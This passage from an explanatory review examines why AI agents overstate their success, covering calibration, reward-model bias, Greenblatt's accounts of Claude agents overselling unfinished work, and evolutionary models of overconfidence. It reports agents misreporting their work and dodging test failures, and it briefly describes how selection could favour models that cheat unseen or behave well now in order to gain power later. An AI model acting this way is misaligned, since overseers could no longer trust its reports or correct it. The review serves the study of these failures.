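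The negative finding is stronger where models differ a lot. On demographic bias, about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and asking about "you" still gave no advantage. The airline evaluation's 0.97 is weaker evidence than it appears, because there were only seven test conditions per model and the models had to predict a long conversation from its opening. Knowledge of AI systems in general may also not explain a small part of the results. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with its own behaviour, mostly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. This could come from self-knowledge or just from a better reading of the questions.

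### Flattering answers in the first person

Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. In the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models given a description estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. On Capability, where a higher rate is better, models gave higher estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points from a description and 2 points with the exact questions. The wording had almost no effect in the evaluation of demographic bias, which measured a difference between groups, so neither a higher nor a lower estimate would make a model look better. This pattern suggests that models flatter themselves rather than generally giving lower numbers when asked about themselves, although Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results.

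Models' more flattering estimates of themselves were sometimes also more accurate than their estimates of AI agents in general. When asked how often they would choose a wrong answer for points, models underestimated their own rate by only 2 percentage points and overestimated the rate of AI agents in general by 31. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, both estimates were far too low, by 42 points for the model itself and 35 for AI agents in general.

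The two wordings may also invite different kinds of answer, because a model may take "would you?" as a question about its standards rather than a request to estimate a frequency. A model asked whether it would give in to a user may answer no and put the rate at zero, yet reason that a typical assistant gives a lot of weight to a confident user and predict 100%. Among the smaller models, 72% of first-person answers from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% of generic ones. Spelling out the misconduct lowered self-estimates further. When the description stated that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, a small Gemini model's average estimate for itself fell from 75% to zero.

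In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found a related bias in word associations. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two AI systems' names beside each. On the public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name, GPT, over Gemini's on 98% of the words. Through the interface for software developers, which lacks the website's opening instructions, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Lehr and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o did not know which model it was without those instructions. The figure rose to 94% when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

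So the preference followed whatever name the instructions had assigned, and carried no information about which model was answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent, and was roughly neutral between the two names when told that it was ChatGPT. Role-play is an obvious explanation, though Gemini's preference did not change when it was instructed to be neutral and unbiased, which is some evidence against role-play.

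Both results show that models can rate something more favorably when it is identified as "me" without describing it more accurately. But the results measure different things, and a model that puts its own name beside pleasant words may still estimate its chances on a database migration realistically. In Blandfort and Pawar's work, the first-person shift was much smaller for exam accuracy than for most kinds of misconduct, so it may not account for much of agents' overconfidence about tasks.

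### Models unsure which model they are

A model that knows AI mainly from older text should also have trouble telling which model it is. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) tested this in December 2026 by asking the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. The models had no system prompt, the opening instructions in which a company normally tells the model its name, and they could give several guesses with a probability for each. They knew their family but not their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

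Older models sometimes misidentified even their own model family. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The question falsely assumed that they were Claude models, so their answers may partly reflect a tendency to go along with users.

Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Recent models underestimated theirs. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, as one would expect if both were describing roughly the same outdated picture of an AI system. He then gave models access to the web and programming tools so they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models that worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they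 must have been released later.

He calls these quick experimental results, and they are weak evidence on their own. A model can be wrong about its name and still have a fair idea of which tasks it will fail. An index score is also an odd thing to estimate, and a model that guesses too low overall may still be good at telling which tasks it can do. The failure to learn from self-testing is harder to dismiss, because the models could gather evidence about themselves and apparently made little use of it. This fits Variengien's suggestion that models remember nothing of the many hard tasks they solved in training.

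The general-picture view predicts that models will underestimate themselves, but the agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied overestimated their chances on particular repairs. Similarly, on Capability, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 percentage points when working from a description, but overestimated it by 7 when they saw the exact questions. With the questions in view, they also overestimated the accuracy of AI agents in general by 5 points. An outdated picture of AI could explain the underestimate but not the overestimate. Flattery can't explain most of the overestimate either, since it was nearly as large for AI agents in general. Perhaps a question looks easier once the model has an answer in mind, whether or not the answer is right.

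### What questions in words may miss

Researchers who find self-specific knowledge in models can reply that these experiments only asked models questions. A model may have information about itself that does not show up in its answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe and Binder and colleagues' specially trained models both seemed to use such information.

Blandfort and Pawar did not look inside the models, but they propose training a probe on a model with public weights to predict its measured rates from its activations. If the probe failed, that would suggest the model lacks the information, at least in a form a simple probe can read. If it succeeded, the information would be present, but the model would have trouble putting it into words. The test would still need a comparison probe, trained on other models' behaviour or on the questions alone, to check that the information was about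 this model.

That last comparison matters because a signal can come from inside a model and still be only about the question. Singh and colleagues showed this by re-examining a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which each model saw sentences about everyday conduct, labeled according to its own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels at least as well. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. This objection applies less to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who compared their probe with an outside classifier.

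The clearest counterexample to the view that models know only about AI systems in general is a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option, and the models could then report those weights accurately. No text about earlier AI systems could have contained the weights, and the researchers controlled for the chance that models had inferred them from the input. The models may have drawn on stored facts rather than inspected their own workings, but a model that has stored facts about itself still has self-specific knowledge. However, these facts were about preferences, which are easier to report than abilities.

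Training experiments give mixed evidence on whether models know their own abilities. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models with public weights to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. In other domains they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option. Consistency is a property of the particular model, so the predictions reflect more than general knowledge of AI systems. But consistency doesn't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time.

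Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why models might predict single answers better than their general tendencies. A model computes the start of its next answer in a single pass through the network, so a probe or further training can pick up that information. How often the model would give in to users across many situations depends on all its weights, and no single pass contains that number. Consistent with this, they found that training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response from 46% to 74% but barely changed its reports about broader tendencies. An agent's chance of completing a long repair seems more like a general tendency than a single answer.

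## The view that training rewards inflated reports without any self-awareness

An agent has to write something at the end of a task whether or not it knows how well it did, and training can shape what it writes. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of inflated reports in how people and programs score them. If favourable reports earn higher scores, reinforcement learning will make them more common. The agent doesn't need to understand this, intend it or have any picture of its own abilities.

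### An agent that claims or hedges

In a simple model, an agent succeeds at a fraction p of its tasks but can't tell which ones. After each task, it either claims success ("The login service is fixed") or hedges ("I changed the login code, but I'm not sure it works"). A true claim earns 1 point. A false claim loses L points if the scorer catches it, which happens with probability d, and earns 1 point otherwise. A hedge earns h points whether or not the work succeeded.

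A claim is true with probability p, false and undetected with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and false and detected with probability (1 − p)d. On average, claiming earns

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L)

Suppose p = 0.4, L = 1 and h = 0.5. If the scorer catches 30% of false claims, claiming earns 0.64 on average, which is more than hedging earns, even though six claims in ten are false. If the scorer catches 60%, claiming earns only 0.28. The two reports earn the same when

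d = (1 − h) / ((1 − p)(1 + L))

which is about 0.42 here.

A more capable agent needs a scorer that catches more false claims. If p rises to 0.7, the break-even detection rate rises to 0.83. A scorer that catches 60% of false claims would therefore train the weaker agent to hedge and the stronger one to claim success every time, including on the 30% of tasks it fails.

Reinforcement learning turns the difference in payoff into a habit. Suppose the agent claims success with probability π, and a single adjustable number θ inside the model sets that probability through the softmax function, which for two choices is π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A larger θ makes claiming more likely. In the simplest form of training, each attempt changes θ by the score multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of whatever the agent wrote. That slope is 1 − π for a claim and −π for a hedge. Since the agent claims with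 probability π and hedges with probability 1 − π, the expected update is

π(1 − π)R(claim) − (1 − π)πR(hedge) = π(1 − π)[R(claim) − R(hedge)]

where R is the average score for each report, and a learning rate scales the whole expression. At a detection rate of 0.3 the difference in score is 0.14. An agent that starts by claiming half the time would need about 95 average updates, at a learning rate of 1, to reach 90%. At a detection rate of 0.6 it would need about 60 to fall to 10%. The probability does not settle at 40%, the agent's true success rate. It keeps moving toward 1 or 0 as long as one report pays better.

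The factor π(1 − π) is largest when claims and hedges are equally common, and it is zero when the agent writes only claims or only hedges. This is a form of Lewontin's requirement of variation, because training can't reward hedging in an agent that never hedges.

The update doesn't depend on what the agent knows about itself. The success rate p affects the average scores, but the agent doesn't have to represent it. The agent could also learn different habits for different kinds of task. If automated tests catch nearly every false claim about code and nobody checks literature summaries, training would favour hedging about code and claiming success on summaries. The agent would only have learned which report to give for each kind of task, even though it would look as if it knew when someone was checking.

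In real training, no single switch controls a model's reports. The same weights do the work and describe it, so a change to one can affect the other. Also, if hidden tests on the code determine the whole score, a confident report and a hedged one earn the same score, and training does not push the report in either direction. The argument therefore applies mainly where a person or a model reads and scores the report.

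### Grading answers as right or wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions. Models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods, after training that is partly meant to stop this. The paper argues that this happens because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

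They propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability c of being right then earns

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

This is the claim-or-hedge model with perfect detection and no credit for hedging. The rule becomes much weaker when the scorer misses errors. With perfect detection, a penalty of 3 points means that answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. If the scorer catches only 30% of errors, that threshold falls to about 17%. At the same detection rate, a penalty of 1 point means that answering always raises the expected score. So a penalty that deters guessing on trivia may do little to deter it in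 long reports that are hard to check.

OpenAI adds in its web article about this work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, but it can influence which versions and training methods a developer keeps. Right-or-wrong scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where they do change the weights.

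Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the effect on developers' choices with four recent models and 4,326 difficult factual questions. To try to reduce errors, they had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. The table shows each model's average score without and with this check. "Accuracy" scoring gives no points for an error, and "penalty" scoring subtracts one point.

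| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty, without check | Penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who compared versions by accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the penalty would adopt it. The ranking of two released OpenAI models similarly depends on the measure. On the same questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

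Kalai and colleagues also told the models how they would score the answers. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher. Without the consistency check, GPT-5's score with a 1-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models evidently had some information about which answers were doubtful, and used more of it when told how answers would be scored. They still used too little of it at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering nothing.

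These results show what accuracy-based selection would favour and that frontier models guess too much. They do not show that such selection caused the excessive guessing, since nobody trained the same model under two scoring systems.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

If the scores used in training inflate confidence, a model should be better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after it. The best-known example is GPT-4, for which OpenAI's 2023 report included two calibration plots on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it noticeably less well afterwards.

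Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) tested this much more widely, in over 650 evaluations of models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models (models that had only learned to predict text) were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, and small ones were calibrated about as well as large ones. Many of the models given further training were not well calibrated, and those were usually overconfident.

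Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated because training penalizes bad predictions. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering those probabilities a little, and training tends to find such simple improvements. This requires the model to anticipate its own answer, which is one reason the researchers did not expect a model to be calibrated when it reasons at length before answering.

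The update rule for claims and hedges explains why reinforcement learning would undo this. Suppose that on some kind of question one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. A model trained to predict text does best by assigning the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training it for correct answers then pushes it to always give the first, because that gets the most reward on average. Its confidence in that answer moves toward 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%, even if no one prefers confident answers.

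A comparison within one family of models supports this account. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to give the answers that raters preferred and less likely to give the ones they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the loss of calibration both to learning from example conversations and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but in this family most of the loss came from preference training.

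But scoring may not be the whole explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also describes a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models trained on conversations are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user gives the same answer. That effect could come from the conversational format alone.

Further training can restore much of the calibration a model has lost. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), such training lowered a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.195 after DPO to 0.024. Training only for low calibration error brought the ECE almost to zero but left the model with 25% accuracy, close to random guessing, so its confidence, like Agent B's, was well calibrated but not useful.

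It isn't clear how far these findings extend to agents, which reason at length before they act. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident in mathematics, because most of their attempts disagreed even though the most common answer was almost always right. Models with further training were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on competition-level ones. Agreement among a model's answers is also not the same thing as what the model reports about its work.

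### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the confidence that models state in words. They first tested the reward models that stand in for human raters in training, adding a line to each answer that gave a confidence from 0 to 10. In one test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random number from 7 to 10 and the other with a random number from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, whether the answer was good or bad. In another test, they paired two answers, one known to be better, and gave the worse answer the high number and the better answer the low one. The reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

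The preference was weaker when the prompt hadn't asked for a confidence rating. Perhaps such ratings are rare in a reward model's training data, and the model treats "Confidence: 2" as a sign of a poor answer, as a reader might. These tests don't show whether human raters have the same preference.

A biased reward model inflates reports only if it scores reports during training. Leng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B in several ways with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In ordinary training, no prompt asked for a confidence rating. In a second version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. In a third, prompts again asked for ratings, but the researchers had first corrected the reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table shows the ECE of the model's stated confidence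 when it answered without reasoning first.

| Questions | Before PPO | PPO, no ratings requested | PPO, ratings requested | Ratings requested, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Science exams | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
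| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for this model it improved calibration on four of the six sets of questions. When the uncorrected reward model could score stated confidence, ECE was worse than before training on five of the six. In that condition, the model's accuracy was 90% on science exams, with an ECE of 0.10, and 50% on professional knowledge, with an ECE of 0.50. A model that answered "10 out of 10" almost every time would produce the same numbers, much as the claim-or-hedge agent always claims when claiming always earns more reward. The model's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets, so its ratings carried almost no information about which answers were right.

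The last two columns are the best evidence here that scoring can cause inflated reports, because the two versions started from the same model, used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. But the evidence is narrow. Asking for ratings generally had less effect in Mistral-7B, where it raised the ECE on science exams only from 0.10 to 0.11 and left it at 0.18 on common-sense questions. Both models were small and answered short questions, and developers may have fixed this bias since 2024.

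Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores. They removed the confidence rating from the answer, scored the rest, and then used

final score = r + w(r − average)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score without the rating, "average" is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the correction. High confidence now adds points to an answer that scores above average and takes them away from one that scores below. The ECE on common-sense questions fell to 0.05. But raising w from 0.5 to 2 also lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models handle users' technical requests, from 14.7 to 13.7. A developer who chose a version by that test would choose the weaker correction.

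### Tasks that are hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies the argument to agents' reports on long tasks. In his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold incomplete work, mostly on large or difficult tasks where no program could easily check the result. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" because the agent acts as if it were trying to appear to have done well, even at the expense of doing well. He thinks the main cause is that the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning creates poor incentives. In the claim-or-hedge model, these tasks have a low detection rate.

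Greenblatt thinks the behaviour comes from a "kludge" of learned motivations that happened to score well in training, rather than from a single goal. He suggests a separate cause for several of them. An agent may skip the difficult parts of a task because an obvious failure would lower its score more than an unnoticed omission. It may stop early because training penalized long attempts, or because an attempt failed outright if it ran out of room in the model's input. It may avoid testing a whole program because failed tests usually went with low scores.

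Several such habits may have worked together in one of Greenblatt's examples. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one operation wait while others continue. It added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code, and the agent said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When he told it to remove them, it did only part of the job and didn't mention the rest. Greenblatt suggests that training had punished both changing tests and making them fail, and that new tests would have made any failure of the new code more obvious. An agent with those habits could produce this result without planning to mislead anyone.

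Having another AI model review the work doesn't fully solve the problem. Greenblatt found that reviewers sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, and that cheating attempts could look better to a reviewer while accomplishing less. Reviewers did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for. If a developer used a general reviewer to score attempts during training, the training might reward misleading write-ups.

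His account explains why the problem would be worst where checking is hardest, but it rests on his own use of the models rather than measurements. He often gave agents unusually difficult tasks and let them work alone for a long time, which he says makes the behaviour more common than in ordinary use. He also had to infer the training incentives from the behaviour. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was also less competent on tasks that are hard to specify or check. He speculates that Anthropic trained its models more on such tasks, which would fit his explanation.

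Greenblatt expected improvement. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for future agents as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.

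Customers complain about failures they notice, so developers have the strongest reason to improve scoring on work that customers can check. If overselling declines on that work but persists elsewhere, that supports Greenblatt's explanation. An equal decline on tasks nobody can check would be harder to explain by better scoring, unless honest reporting had spread from the tasks where training rewarded it.

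### Imitation, inability and deception

Inflated reports could also come from the text that models learn from, because people overstate their work. For example, programmers sometimes write that a bug is fixed when it isn't. If imitation is the main cause, reports should already be inflated before reinforcement learning, and the inflation shouldn't depend much on how well the scorer checks them. Base models are well calibrated, but this is only weak evidence against imitation because it concerns factual questions. A base model could be well calibrated about capital cities and still end every repair log with "fixed" because people usually do. A direct test would give a base model the logs of failed repairs, have it write the final reports, and compare them with reports from the same model after reinforcement learning. Imitation and selection could also both contribute, if models learn to claim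 success from human writing and training then strengthens that tendency. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the base stage can also reduce what models copy from people, such as common misconceptions.

Agents may also be bad at finding their own mistakes. The claim-or-hedge agent is assumed to have this problem, which is why its reports are uninformative. The problem doesn't by itself explain why the reports are too favourable, because an agent that knew only its average success rate could state that rate, 40%, every time and be perfectly calibrated. But inability can still produce optimism, because an agent fixes the faults it finds and leaves the ones it misses. Its finished work then looks clean to it, even if no one ever rewarded a favourable report. If this explanation is right, overclaiming will decline as agents get better at finding faults, and changing only the scoring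 will make no difference. The second prediction failed for the small models that Leng and colleagues trained, whose stated confidence changed with the reward model. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with agents on long tasks, and Greenblatt concedes that for many of his examples he can't tell whether the agent lacked the ability or had learned to make its work look good.

Deliberate deception also requires the agent to know that it failed and to claim success because it expects to get away with it. For an agent that knows it has failed, claiming success earns 1 − d(1 + L) on average. With the numbers used earlier, this is more than the 0.5 points for hedging only when the detection rate is below 0.25, whereas an agent that can't tell success from failure does better by claiming success at any detection rate up to 0.42. Between those two rates, an agent that knows when it has failed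 and wants the highest score would admit its failures, while an agent that can't tell would learn to claim success every time. Stricter scoring should therefore stop deception before it stops learned overclaiming. Researchers could test this by training copies of one agent with different detection rates, though they would also need evidence of what each copy knew.

A deceptive agent should also respond to new information about the risk of being caught. If someone told it that an auditor would repeat all its work, it should become more honest, even on a kind of task that was never audited in training. An agent acting from learned habits should respond mainly to signs that accompanied stricter scoring in training. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a language model's training text includes a great deal about auditors and the model may apply a habit in new situations.

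Greenblatt thinks deliberate deception is the less likely explanation for the models he used. He hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and they usually admitted unfinished work when he asked. This is only modest evidence, since an agent trained to answer direct questions honestly could still mislead people by leaving things out.

He also describes how selection could eventually favour deception. Developers compare training methods and keep the ones whose models behave well in use. If training still rewards cheating, this selection favours models that cheat for high scores in training but not where users would notice. Some of these models might have learned habits that don't carry over to ordinary use. Others might deliberately behave well now so that they can gain power later. The developers' comparison would not distinguish the two kinds of model.

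## When competition favours overestimating one's own strength

Agents also compete with each other after training, for instance when a company chooses between two coding products. An agent might then gain from overrating itself even if nobody has ever scored its reports. The best-known argument for this comes from evolutionary biology. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, note that most drivers rate themselves above average, and that 94% of college professors rate their teaching above average. This overconfidence is a puzzle because people who misjudge their own strength should make worse decisions, so natural selection should remove the error.

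### A contest between two rivals

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; final version in *Nature*, 2011) proposed a model in which selection can favour overestimating one's own strength. Two individuals, i and j, can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims it, neither gains anything.

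Their strengths are θᵢ and θⱼ, and i's true advantage is a = θᵢ − θⱼ. Neither rival can see the other's strength exactly. Individual i perceives j's strength as θⱼ + νᵢ, where the error νᵢ is either +ε or −ε with equal probability. It perceives its own strength as θᵢ + kᵢ, where kᵢ is a fixed bias. A positive k means overconfidence, a negative k means underconfidence, and k = 0 means no bias. Each individual follows one rule, which is to claim the resource if it thinks it is the stronger:

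θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ

Its expected fitness, meaning its average gain, is

E(f) = p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O r

where p_W is the probability of winning a fight, p_L the probability of losing one, and p_O the probability of getting the resource unopposed.

Suppose ε = 0.5, the rival is unbiased, and i's true advantage is equally likely to be +0.6, +0.3, −0.3 or −0.6. The table compares an unbiased i with one whose bias is 0.5.

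| True advantage | Unbiased i claims | Overconfident i claims | Rival claims | Change in i's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | always | always | never | 0 |
| +0.3 | half the time | always | half the time | 0.5r − 0.25c |
| −0.3 | half the time | half the time | half the time | 0 |
| −0.6 | never | half the time | always | −0.5c |

The bias changes i's behaviour in only two cases. At +0.3, an unbiased individual backs down half the time, when it overestimates its rival, even though it would win any fight. The overconfident individual claims the resource then too, and gets it unopposed half the time because the rival is also unsure. At −0.6, overconfidence leads it into fights that it always loses. The changes add up to 0.5r − 0.75c, so the bias is beneficial when r/c is greater than 1.5.

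In the example, large and small advantages are equally common. Johnson and Fowler assume a bell-shaped distribution, in which rivals are usually close in strength. If the advantage has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an overconfident newcomer with k = 0.5 beats an unbiased population once r/c exceeds about 1.28. As the errors grow, this threshold falls towards 0.5. (For ε = 1 the paper's supplement prints a threshold of 2.37, but the payoffs it lists give 0.90.)

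### Which populations are stable

A newcomer's success also depends on the biases of the rest of the population, which change as successful types spread. Johnson and Fowler therefore looked for equilibria, which are populations that no newcomer with a different bias can invade.

| Ratio r/c | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident (k = ε) |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident (k = ε) and underconfident (k = −ε) individuals, or everyone unbiased if perception errors are small enough |
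| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident (k = −ε), or, with moderate errors, a mix of very underconfident (k = −2ε) and unbiased individuals |

These results assume that every error has the same size. When Johnson and Fowler drew the errors from a normal distribution, the threshold for overconfidence fell to about r/c = 0.7. Underconfidence prevailed below that threshold. Unbiased individuals were stable only where benefits and costs balanced exactly. The threshold stayed at about 0.7 with three rivals, but fell to 0.45 when the winner of a fight bore only a fifth of the loser's cost.

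In both versions, the best bias grows with the perception error. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most extreme overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, such as those involving new technologies or untested enemies, if the prize is large compared with the cost of competing. If the cost is larger relative to the prize, they expect extreme caution.

Selection favours only limited overconfidence. In a classic model of animal conflict, the Hawk always claims the resource, which makes it in effect infinitely overconfident, and the Dove never claims it, which makes it infinitely underconfident. A moderately overconfident individual does better than either, because it still backs down from rivals that look much stronger.

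Selection also doesn't make the population better off. When r = 2c and ε = 0.5, Johnson and Fowler's formulas give an average gain of 0.81c in an unbiased population and 0.66c in an overconfident one. Fights break out in 10% of contests in the unbiased population and 34% in the overconfident one. But an individual that gave up its bias would do worse than its overconfident neighbours, so the bias remains.

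### Inflated beliefs and bold decisions

An individual with accurate beliefs could behave the same way by claiming the resource whenever its rival seemed less than 0.5 stronger. Van Veelen and Nowak describe the two possibilities as either a simple rule combined with overconfidence or full rationality without overconfidence. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that a taste for risk could also produce the same choices, but think evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it requires less calculation.

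In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) argues that natural selection should normally change the decision rule and leave the belief accurate. Suppose a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth the risk, but a person acts only when the chance seems to be above 50%. Evolution could make that person believe the chance is 70%, or it could lower the threshold for acting to 30%. Lowering the threshold is better because other decisions may use the same belief. Pinker compares inflating the belief to correcting a habit of dressing too warmly by making the thermometer read 5 degrees too high. The next time it freezes, the person leaves the potted plants outside to die because the thermometer shows a safe temperature.

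An agent that overestimates its chances could cause itself similar trouble. If it uses the same estimate to decide whether to bid for a repair, how many tests to run and when to ask for help, an inflated estimate that wins the job will also lead it to run too few tests. A habit of writing confident bids, separate from the estimate, wouldn't have that side effect. But Pinker's argument concerns beliefs that others can't see, whereas customers see an agent's stated probability and respond to it. Selection can therefore inflate the stated probability directly, even if the information inside the model doesn't change.

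Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise distinguish biased beliefs, which may lead to the best available behaviour, from biased outcomes, which are by definition worse than they could be. They criticize both Johnson and Fowler's kind of explanation and the idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others. They suggest that a better theory would include the limits of the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, use such limits to argue that biases can be adaptive. If a brain can't easily adjust its decision rule for every kind of contest, a biased belief may be the best solution it can reach.

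The philosopher Anneli Jefferson examines the broader theory that optimism evolved because missing an opportunity did more harm than trying and failing. She finds conceptual problems in matching this theory to the human data, and some evidence against it.

### When a false belief itself is useful

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, asked which false beliefs, if any, evolution could have favoured for their own sake. To qualify, a belief must come from a mind that is working normally, which excludes delusions caused by brain damage. It must have been useful systematically rather than by luck. It must be a real belief, not just a policy of acting as if something were true. And the false belief itself must cause the benefit, not merely accompany something useful.

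A car mirror that makes objects look farther away comes close but fails the last condition, because the benefit comes from the wider view and the distortion is only a side effect. A better model would be an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead overnight to give its owner more time. It would work only until the owner noticed, and McKay and Dennett knew of no such product.

After considering a range of candidates, they concluded that only positive illusions qualify, such as an inflated opinion of one's abilities or of one's control over events. Among the commentators who disagreed, Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful false beliefs are common but that positive illusions are a weak example of them. Millikan (2010) doubts that even positive illusions meet the conditions.

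Johnson and Fowler's model shows that a willingness to challenge slightly stronger rivals can be an advantage. McKay and Dennett would count that willingness as a policy unless the individual also believed it was stronger, so the model doesn't settle this dispute. Similarly, an agent's bid for a job it will probably fail doesn't alone show that it overestimates itself, because the job might be worth attempting with a 20% chance of success.

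### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

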